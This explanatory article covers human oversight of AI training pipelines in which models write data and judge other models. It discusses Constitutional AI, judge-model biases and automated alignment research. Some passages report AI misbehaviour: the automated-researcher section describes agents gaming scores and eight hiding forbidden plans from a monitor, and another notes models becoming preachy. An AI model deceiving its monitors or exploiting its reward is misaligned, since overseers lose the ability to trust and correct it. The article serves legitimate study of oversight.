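# Human oversight of pipelines in which AI systems generate feedback or data for other AI systems

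## What are these pipelines, and where can people check them?

A training pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw text into a usable AI model. In the early 2020s, people did most of the teaching in the later steps. They wrote example answers, compared a model's answers and marked the better one. Developers now hand much of that work to other AI models. One model writes training examples, another judges them, and a third learns from the result. Synthetic data is training data written by a model. AI feedback means scores, preferences or critiques that one model gives on another's output, which developers then use in training.

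Human oversight of such a pipeline means people steering, checking and correcting it. The main difficulty is the volume of data. OpenThoughts 3, a public dataset of model-written reasoning from 2025, contains roughly 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 250 years to finish it.

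### How a language model learns

Training starts with pretraining. The developer runs a very large body of text through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the network so that it better predicts each token from the ones before. The network learns grammar and facts this way, and gains some ability to reason. The resulting base model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

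In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model to imitate example answers, each paired with a prompt. This teaches the model to answer questions, and to do so in a certain style. Developers continue training after this step, according to a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), because good example answers are expensive to write and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct response. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

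Developers collect preference data by showing a person a prompt with two answers and asking which is better. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers only "Jacob Zuma". The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source because offices change hands. The choice shows only which answer the person preferred, so the "chosen" answer in a dataset may be wrong. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from a comparison in which both answers are wrong.

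No set of comparisons covers everything a model might write. The developer therefore trains a separate reward model to predict them. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

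If two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gaps, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A reward model can therefore rank answers, but a single score doesn't show whether an answer is good.

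Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to use. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Formally, the developer looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy of the model from before this stage, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the people whose choices it predicts. Without it, training can push the language model towards answers that exploit the reward model's weak spots and are no better for anyone who reads them.

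OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method was later used for ChatGPT, was trained in these stages mostly on human-made data. According to Lambert, it used roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

### What changes when models write and judge

A model can do the human part of each of these stages. It can write new prompts from a few seed examples, answer them, choose between the answers and filter out the bad ones. Lambert describes all of this as ordinary practice. He dates the change to models of GPT-4's class, the first reliable enough to act as judge models, which are language models that developers ask to score or compare outputs. Cost also encouraged the change, since a contract for human preference data worth about $500,000 counts as a small one.

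Tülu 3, an openly published recipe from 2024, shows the new proportions. It uses about a million example answers, most of them synthetic, then about a million preference pairs, then some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Scoring those answers requires neither a person nor a judge model, though someone still has to decide what counts as correct. Recipes have since gained more stages, and developers now often train several specialist models, each in one field, whose output is used to train a single "student" model. Lambert counts nine such specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, both from mid-2026. Developers still use human data, but the balance between human and AI preferences in the newest models is not public.

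One developer, Anthropic, describes the loop in outline. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document in which people set out how Claude should behave and why. Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations, write responses that fit it, and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train future versions of Claude on all of these. The practice grew out of Constitutional AI, a technique the company has used since 2023.

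### A running example

Reduced to its parts, and with round numbers, a pipeline of this kind works as follows.

1. People write a specification, the rules that say how the model should behave, and collect a set of seed prompts.
2. Model A expands the seeds into 10,000 prompts and writes two answers to each.
3. Model B, the judge, compares each pair against the specification and picks the better answer.
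4. Developers train model C on the 10,000 choices. They can fit a reward model and then use reinforcement learning, or use a method such as direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model.
5. C takes A's place, and the next round begins.

Preference data tends to work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, since models differ in how they write. A batch of pairs therefore becomes less useful as the model changes, so developers generate a new one. What C learned from B's choices in one round then shapes the answers that B compares in the next.

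One person spending three minutes on each pair would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, to read a single round. Builders of these pipelines don't intend to read every pair, but people can act on a pipeline at seven points.

1. They can change the specification. All of B's choices depend on it, so a vague or mistaken sentence here can do damage everywhere downstream, and it is short enough for people to read in full. Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority over any other training or instruction, and asked outside experts (and earlier Claude models) for comments while writing it.
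2. They can choose the seed prompts. Apart from very hard tasks, Lambert finds, prompts are now the main use of human-written data, because they fix the range of subjects a model trains on. If no seed prompt concerns medicines for children, A will probably write few pairs about them, and careful judging by B cannot fill the gap.
3. They can label some pairs themselves and compare their choices with B's. The labels are worth something only if the people have not copied B's answers. Their purpose is to test the judge, so they need not enter C's training at all.
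4. They can read a sample of the data before training starts. A reader is open to problems that a score for B would not show, such as a hundred near-identical answers, or a falsehood that appears in both halves of a pair. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, its report on those models' training and testing, mentions automatic filters for duplicates and unwanted material, and has a section on reviewing training data for cheating and lying, among other things.
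5. They can test the finished model. Anthropic pays crowd workers to probe its models with hostile prompts and has outside evaluators test different versions, though it ran most of the tests on these two models itself. A test of C can expose a fault without showing which of the 10,000 pairs caused it.
6. They can refuse to release C. The running example also contains a quieter decision of the same kind, which is whether C may replace A. A model that never reaches the public can still write the next round's training data.
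7. They can act on reports from users: complaints, thumbs up or down, choices between two answers side by side. Real use turns up rare faults. Monitoring inside Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. At that rate, a test of 1,000 typical prompts would have less than a one-in-ten chance of showing a single case. The drawback is delay, since C may have written another 10,000 pairs by the time the reports come in.

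### Approving, watching and setting aims

The literature sorts what people do at these points into three forms of oversight, which AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* defines most plainly. With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision before anything acts on it. With a human on the loop, people monitor the system as it runs. With a human in command, people shape the overall goals and how the system is used. Definitions vary a little. For example, the online guide *Human Agency and Oversight* describes human-in-the-loop as a capability for people to intervene in every decision. A reviewer who may stop any pair but opens very few would arguably meet that definition.

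Approving each item is the strictest arrangement. If people had to approve all 10,000 pairs, B would save them no work, but a team can practically approve every change to the specification and every release because there are few of them.

Checking only the exceptions takes less of people's time. Developers could ask B to judge each pair twice, with the answers in swapped order, and send a person only the pairs on which its two verdicts differ. If that happens 3% of the time, the person reads 300 pairs. But a pair that B misjudges the same way in both orders is never flagged and goes straight into C's training. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, lists among common mistakes about human oversight the belief that an automated system will hand over to a person when it meets an unusual case. The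 system may have no mechanism for doing so, even when its uncertainty is high.

Setting aims and reviewing totals takes the least human time. At this level, humans determine the system's "high-level functioning", as *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) puts it. In the running example, they would then check how often B agreed with the human labels in the round, how many pairs fell under each subject, and how C's test results compare with A's. Nobody has to read individual pairs, and averages can hide serious errors. For example, B could agree with people on 95% of all pairs and still be wrong on all 200 that concern medicines for children.

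### What makes a check meaningful

Putting a person at one of these points doesn't guarantee effective oversight. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful when the person is actively involved and improves the system's decisions. Sterz and colleagues (2024) state in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power over what happens, access to the knowledge they need, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role, which roughly means they want to do the job properly.

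A check on a training pipeline is meaningful when the reviewer has the evidence, the competence to understand it, the time to use it, and the power to stop or change the work. To check B's choices, a reviewer needs to see the prompt, both answers and the relevant part of the specification. The competence required depends on the pair. Two answers about a child's dose, for example, call for a pharmacist or a doctor. The reviewer also needs as many minutes as the pair takes, and a bad result has to hold up the batch. A contractor who gets twenty seconds a pair, and whose objections go into a file that no one has to open before training starts, lacks at least the time and the power.

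Organisations often give staff the power to override a system but make it hard to use. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS recounts that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent out automated welfare debt notices from 2016 to 2019, staff in theory had the power and understanding to stop wrong notices, but their targets rewarded the number processed. Data labellers paid per item are in a similar position, which is a good reason to keep in mind Sterz and colleagues' condition about intentions.

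Data protection law can set a stricter standard. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, updated in March 2026, covers automated decisions that significantly affect individuals, such as refusals of credit or benefits. For human involvement to count, a trained person with authority to change the outcome should consider the relevant data every time, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough because they miss some decisions. Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens long before any particular decision. Under that standard, only approving all 10,000 pairs would be enough, and writing the specification would not count.

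That part of the standard doesn't suit training data well. The ICO is protecting the person who was refused credit, who isn't helped by a check of other people's cases. A training pair is not normally a decision about anyone. The pairs affect C together, so people need to decide whether to train on the batch and whether to release C, and a well-drawn sample can be real evidence for both decisions. The timing requirement does still apply, so people have to check while they can still change the result. This is easier in a training pipeline than in a self-driving car, whose safety driver may have a second or two to react, because the 10,000 pairs can stay on a disk until someone has read enough of them.

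## What do people still decide when models write the feedback and the data?

Judge models that compare answers against written rules, as B does in the running example, date back to work Anthropic published in December 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful answers. People would write a short list of principles, and a model would apply it. *Constitutional AI* describes this list as the only human oversight in the method. That is fair for the harm labels, but people did a good deal of other work in the project.

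### Constitutional AI

The developers began with a model that they had trained on human preferences to be helpful and nothing more. Such a model will often go along with a dangerous request. They put it through a cycle of critique and revision:

1. They gave the model a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer. In one example the user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for the job.
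2. They picked one of 16 principles at random and told the model to criticise its answer on that basis. It wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. They told it to rewrite the answer in light of the critique. The new answer advised against the plan.
4. They repeated this until they had four revisions for each prompt. Then they fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.

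A reviewer checking this data would do better to read the revised answers than the critiques. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revised answers were generally less harmful anyway. With large models, asking for a revision without a critique first worked about as well. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

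In the second stage, a model compares answers in place of people. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. The developers then give a separate feedback model a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, both answers and one principle, again drawn at random from 16. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The developers record the probability that the feedback model assigns to each option, so a close call is recorded as, say, 60 to 40 rather than as a clear win. They then train a reward model to predict these comparisons and use it for reinforcement learning as usual.

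The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still made about 43% of the comparisons. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts (a model generated the other 140,335) and all the prompts for the helpfulness comparisons. Crowd workers then tested the resulting models by making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. They rated the models trained on AI harm labels as less harmful than those trained on human harm labels.

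Writing a principle affects far more labels than judging a single pair. If 16 principles share 182,831 comparisons at random, each one governs roughly 11,400 labels. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and thought a larger group should redo the work before anyone relied on it. Rewriting a principle also changes many labels at once, so mistakes can be corrected quickly, without the new round of comparisons that human labels would require. When Bai and colleagues trained their models for too long, the models became preachy and told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

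People also decided what the crowd workers should reward, and this makes the main result harder to interpret. In earlier work, Anthropic asked workers to choose the more harmless answer. They tended to choose evasive refusals, so the models learned to evade. For the 2022 tests, the company told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objection whenever two answers were equally harmless. This put the models trained on human harm labels at a disadvantage, because their data was collected under the old instruction. Some of the apparent advantage of AI labels probably comes from the better instruction.

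### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google made a cleaner comparison using three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Each task had an existing set of human comparisons. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the choices that PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, made about the same data. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2. To reduce the effect of answer order, they had PaLM 2 Large judge every pair twice, with the answers swapped, and averaged the results.

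For summaries, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they preferred them equally often. For harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of answers as harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels, and 64% before either. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as the human ones.

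The researchers concluded that their method does not depend on human annotation. That is true of the training labels, but they used human judgements to choose the AI judge's instructions. For each task, they tried several sets of instructions and kept the one that led the judge to agree best with human choices on 3,000 to 4,000 examples. For summaries, they used only pairs on which the annotators had been confident. Detailed instructions like those given to human raters helped on only some tasks, so a developer can't assume that a longer specification makes a better judge.

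The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old and its tasks produce short texts that an ordinary evaluator can read in full. The two sets of labels could also contain different mistakes despite their equal win rates. According to Liu and colleagues, the developer has replaced the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does, and must ask how any bias in the model's preferences affects what the next model learns.

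In one variant in the study, Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model and had a judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. Evaluators preferred the result to the starting model 74% of the time for summaries and 66% for helpful dialogue, where the judge and the model in training had started as the same model. This variant matters for oversight because it leaves no batch of 10,000 labelled pairs for someone to read before training. People have to test the judge beforehand, or watch the scores and be ready to stop the run.

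### From principles to specifications and rubrics

In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the labels, and the model being trained learns only from those labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the text of the rules. OpenAI used it on its o-series, its first models trained to reason at length before answering.

The developers first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. They took prompts sorted by type of risk, added the relevant part of the safety policy to each, and had a model write its reasoning and an answer. A reward model with access to the policy filtered these examples. The developers then deleted the policy text from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the filtered examples, so that it learned to recall and apply the policy unaided. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with scores from the same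 reward model.

OpenAI needed no human-written or human-labelled answers for this. People wrote the policies and had to decide how to test whether the model followed them. They had to check for two opposite faults, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and OpenAI reported that its o1 model improved on both. The design relies heavily on one reward model. If that model misapplies a clause, it can let bad examples through the filter and then reward the same mistake during reinforcement learning. People would have to catch that with a test that doesn't use the same reward model.

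Specifications have become longer, and models now help to write them. Each of Anthropic's 2022 principles was a single instruction. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company's current constitution, is a detailed document that lists "several Claude models" among its authors. A person still has to decide which of the models' suggestions to accept.

Developers also write criteria for individual tasks. Lambert describes how judge models led to rubric-based rewards, which extend reinforcement learning to questions without a checkable answer. A rubric lists what a good answer should do. For a question about a child's fever, it might require a dose based on weight and a warning about when to see a doctor, and penalize any answer that suggests aspirin. The judge model checks each answer against the list. A doctor who writes that rubric affects every answer the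 model being trained tries on that question, perhaps thousands. If the doctor forgets to include aspirin, the rubric won't penalize it in any of them.

### Current practice

Models have replaced human data more for some tasks than for others. In Lambert's account, models now write most example answers, because they do it better than most people can at scale. It is less clear whether they can replace human preference data. Academic studies find that synthetic preferences perform comparably, yet leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In testing, judge models do much of the scoring, but people still have to create the benchmarks and the correct answers. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, call reinforcement learning from human feedback "dominant for alignment".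 However, a method can keep that name while models supply a growing share of the labels, so the description doesn't establish how much labelling people still do.

Some of the newest feedback would be hard for a person to inspect at all. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a teacher model rates it token by token. In one common version, the feedback on token $a_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(a_t)}{p_{\text{student}}(a_t)}$$

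where the two probabilities are those that the teacher and the student give the token, in view of the prompt and the answer so far. If the teacher gives a word a 60% chance and the student 30%, the feedback is about +0.69 and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher gives it only 10%, the feedback is about −1.10. For 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each, that makes five million numbers, none of which comes with a reason. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with newer forms of distillation. Developers who use several teachers can decide how much weight each one gets on each kind of prompt. They also choose the teachers and the prompts, and these decisions are small enough in number for people to review.

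Company reports confirm the use of synthetic data but give few details. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists a proprietary mix of public internet data, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models". An outsider can't tell from this description which models generated the data or what share they contributed. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, lists training data and methods among the details Anthropic did not disclose about the two models.

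Anthropic has been more open about the kinds of material it uses. On its Alignment Science blog in 2026, it describes aligning Claude using model-written documents that fit the constitution, example answers to difficult questions, and a varied set of reinforcement learning tasks. All three made its models less likely to misbehave in tests designed to elicit misbehavior, including tests unlike their training. Most of those experiments used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. This information is useful, but assessing the oversight would also require knowing how many items people read, how often they disagreed with the AI judge, and what happened next.

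### How practitioners checked the output

Interviews fill part of this gap. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 19 people building generative AI and 10 experts on responsible AI between May and August 2024. They came from 14 organisations in the United States. Fifteen of the builders worked in industry and four in universities, and nearly all of them worked on text.

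At almost every stage, the builders used other models to produce data or scores for the one under development. The study calls these auxiliary models. They wrote legal documents and medical records to stand in for real ones that were off limits for privacy reasons. They also produced examples for fine-tuning, simulated users, attacked the new model with hostile prompts and scored its replies. In some teams, a model had also written the scoring rubric. Several participants did not at first think of the models' scores as data, which suggests that a team can hand over part of its judging without deciding to.

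Their reasons were mostly practical. One participant said that a security expert could spend up to 45 minutes on a single hostile test conversation. Another worked at a company where dozens of teams evaluated models every week, far more than human reviewers could score. Participants often chose the auxiliary model casually, taking whatever their organisation had available or assuming that the newest model would be best.

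Most teams checked the output by looking through some of it, which participants called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One team inspected examples every few weeks. Another generated a dataset, scrolled through it and asked whether it made sense. This can catch errors. One team had asked a model to play users from different social and cultural backgrounds, and found that all the responses were about tacos. A single example in the prompt mentioned Mexican food, and it had overridden other instructions. Someone noticed the problem as soon as they looked, but most errors are harder to spot.

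More systematic checks were rarer. A few teams ran small studies with doctors or other specialists, or trained a model on a small synthetic dataset to see whether performance improved. One team treated outputs as good if the auxiliary model's own confidence in them was above 90%, and acknowledged that this was circular. Participants struggled to define good synthetic data, particularly when no real data existed for comparison. Some settled for counting distinct examples, although a dataset can contain many distinct examples and still leave out a group of people.

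Deadlines made all this worse. One participant said that people "just don't want to do" validation because everything was urgent, and another described several failed attempts to document synthetic data properly. Kapania and colleagues found that teams rarely prioritised documentation, sometimes because they thought the code or prompts were a sufficient record. The sample is too small to show how common these habits are, and practice may well have changed since 2024. But the interviews give reason to doubt that teams use the time saved on labelling for checking.

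### When agents devise the training method

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner went well beyond having AI generate data. They had AI agents invent and test ways of training other models to behave better. The researchers picked ten failures to target, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), giving in to jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty. The target models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

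Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. An agent read a literature survey compiled by other agents, chose a method, and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. A monitoring model then checked the code against the rules. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, a separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings. This went on for up to 48 hours, or until the scores levelled off.

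People had already decided what counted as success. For each failure they chose three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve, and another that the agents never saw. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues then combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values together before taking the root. This stopped the agents from neglecting a difficult benchmark, because a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third gets a combined score of zero, compared with 53% under an ordinary average.

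The team also inspected roughly 25 raw examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark. They checked whether the answer key was right and whether the test drew out the behaviour in question. With four to six benchmarks for each of ten failures, that comes to about 2,000 to 3,000 items. The agents then produced 1,601 methods, many more than people could have checked by rerunning them, and people left most of the measuring to machines.

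For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

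Human research ideas added little even as a starting point. Thirty runs that began from a researcher's proposal did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The choice of benchmarks mattered much more. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over to other tests.

People set a rule that no method could significantly harm general ability, but the test for it was too weak to catch real damage. It used samples of 200 to 300 questions on knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. With samples that small, a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before it broke the rule. All ten winning methods passed, although their scores for following instructions fell, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A larger sample or a stricter threshold could have changed which methods won.

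People also wrote the rules against cheating, which barred the agents from copying a stronger model's answers or using benchmark data. A monitor that reviewed their work afterwards confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most involved resubmitting the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight an agent tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these became a reported method. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and it may have missed some cases, so the true figure could be higher.

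A smaller experiment was closer to the running example, in which one model's work trains its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. People set the training method, and Sonnet 5 could change only the data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it produced a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been working towards that audit, and the full training also has to address many problems the audit did not cover.

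All this depends on having something to measure. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks for that reason, and they note that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is new or too rare to have a test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Agents could then produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, leaving developers confident in a model they had failed to align. The August results are not evidence against that argument, because people had decided in advance how to recognise success.

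Across these cases, people label fewer single items and make more decisions that each affect thousands of them.

| Task | When people work item by item | When models do the bulk of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | People write or collect each prompt | People choose the seed prompts and the range of subjects |
| Example answers | People write each answer | People write the specification and choose the teacher model |
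| Preferences | People compare pairs of answers | People write principles or rubrics, and label a smaller set to test the judge |
| Data cleaning | People read items and discard bad ones | People set the filters and read samples |
| Fixing a known failure | Researchers devise a method and run the experiments | People choose the failure, the measures, the rules and the budget |
| Testing the finished model | People question the model and rate its answers | People choose and check the benchmarks, keep some hidden, and rate a share of the answers |

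## How far can a model's judgement replace a person's?

In the running example, people write the specification and model B makes the 10,000 choices that apply it. Whether B can replace people in making these choices depends on how often it is wrong and how similar its mistakes are. Random mistakes partly cancel out when model C trains on all the pairs, but if B keeps making the same mistake, C learns it as though it were a rule.

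### Cost, consistency and agreement

Lee and colleagues found that a model judge is far cheaper than human labellers. It is also faster, and B can finish in hours a batch that would take one person months. Model judges are more consistent than people, who get tired and read the same clause differently. B applies the same instructions to every pair, and developers can set it up so that it nearly always gives the same verdict on the same input. If they reword one principle and rerun the batch, they can attribute most of the changed verdicts to the new wording.

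Model judges also agree with people fairly often. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. That result did much to gain acceptance for model judges, but it concerns a model that developers replaced long ago.

Recent accuracy figures for model judges vary widely. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges on pairs that people had already labelled. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, agreeing with the human label 83.9% of the time. JudgeLM-7B, a small model fine-tuned for judging, managed 53.4%, little better than chance. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) of Microsoft Research, in *Opening LLM Judges*, ran 50 open-weight judges on eight public benchmarks. Average agreement was 57.7%, or 62.5% when they showed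 each judge the answers in both orders and averaged the results. Even with that correction, the average ranged from 45.6% on one benchmark to 81.5% on another. Because no single figure is useful for all model judges, a developer needs to know how well its own judge does on pairs like the ones that judge will see.

### Random and systematic error

At 84% agreement, B would differ from people on about 1,600 of the 10,000 pairs. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise is random error, such as when people misread a pair or click the wrong button, and these mistakes point in different directions. Bias is systematic error, which points the same way each time.

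Suppose developers use $n$ independent labels to estimate how often people prefer the longer of two answers. The expected squared error of the estimate is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

where $b$ is the bias that all the labels share and $s$ is the random spread of a single label, about 0.5 for a choice between two near-equal options. With 100 unbiased human labels, the estimate will typically be off by 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 by half a point. If B leans towards longer answers by 5 points, 10,000 of its labels will still be off by about 5 points, and so will a million.

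People share errors too, especially when they follow the same instruction, as Anthropic found when its crowd workers rewarded evasive refusals. But they do so to a lesser degree than models, because a crowd contains many different people, whereas a single set of weights produces all of B's labels.

### Tests that reveal a bias

A model acting as a judge can give a wrong verdict because it lacks knowledge or because it is biased. For example, it might accept 7 as the square root of 36 because it gets the arithmetic wrong, or because that answer is longer or worded more confidently, which is a bias. Zhou and colleagues built a test called JudgeBiasBench to isolate errors caused by bias.

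They started with pairs for which people had recorded a preference, and introduced one irrelevant feature at a time, covering 12 kinds of bias. For features of style, a model rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one while keeping the content as close as possible. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked that the better answer was still better. The score is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that the change turned wrong:

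$$\text{bias sensitivity} = \frac{\text{verdicts right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts right before the change}}$$

The table gives results for seven of the 18 judges, in per cent. The last column averages all 12 biases.

| Judge | Agreement with people before the change | Position | Length | Formatting | Claimed majority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 10.2 |
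| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4 | 7.9 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 15.1 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 9.1 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4 | 25.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 45.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 21.7 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1 | 52.8 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 43.6 | 35.2 |
| Prometheus-7B | 66.1 | 30.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 25.2 | 42.4 |

Position bias is the easiest bias to test for, because developers only have to swap the two answers and ask the judge again. Qwen3-8B chose correctly 86.4% of the time when the better answer came first, but it changed almost half of those correct verdicts after the swap. JudgeBiasBench measures only bias towards the first answer, so developers should also check for judges that favour the second.

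Length bias is harder to test for because longer answers often are better, so the test has to lengthen the worse answer without improving it. Even o4-mini, which was steady under swapping, changed 30.5% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer was lengthened. For the "claimed majority" column, the researchers used an even simpler test, leaving both answers unchanged and adding a statement that most people preferred the worse one. Stating the writer's race before the better answer also had an effect, overturning 55% of the correct verdicts from one reward model based on Tülu 3.

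These rates partly measure instability, because changing a pair can also turn wrong verdicts right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, a fall of more than 21 points. But the filter may have made the test too easy, because the researchers dropped any pair in which the longer answer also misled Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 291 of the original 500 length pairs remained. All the judges in the table are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

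A developer who compares models only by how often they agree with people on ordinary pairs would miss these weaknesses. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 agreed with the human labels 83.0% and 83.1% of the time, but the changes overturned 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

Correcting one bias in a model judge can expose another. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on benchmarks including the adversarial part of LLMBar, where pairs are designed so that the worse answer looks better. The judges agreed with people on 48.3% of these pairs, compared with a median of 89% on the easy part of LLMBar. Averaging over both answer orders, the standard correction for position bias, lowered agreement on the adversarial pairs to 45.6%, because position bias had been hiding some of the judges' bias towards longer answers. Always picking the shorter answer would have scored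 79.9%.

The judges had the information they needed to avoid some of their failures on the adversarial pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier on each model's internal activations, using human labels, and it picked the better answer 84.6% of the time. After they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, it still scored 68.6%, against 50.7% for a control with shuffled labels. A developer would need human labels and access to the model's weights to do this. The classifier also gained almost nothing on benchmarks where length was a poor guide to the better answer.

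### Preference for its own answers and its relatives' answers

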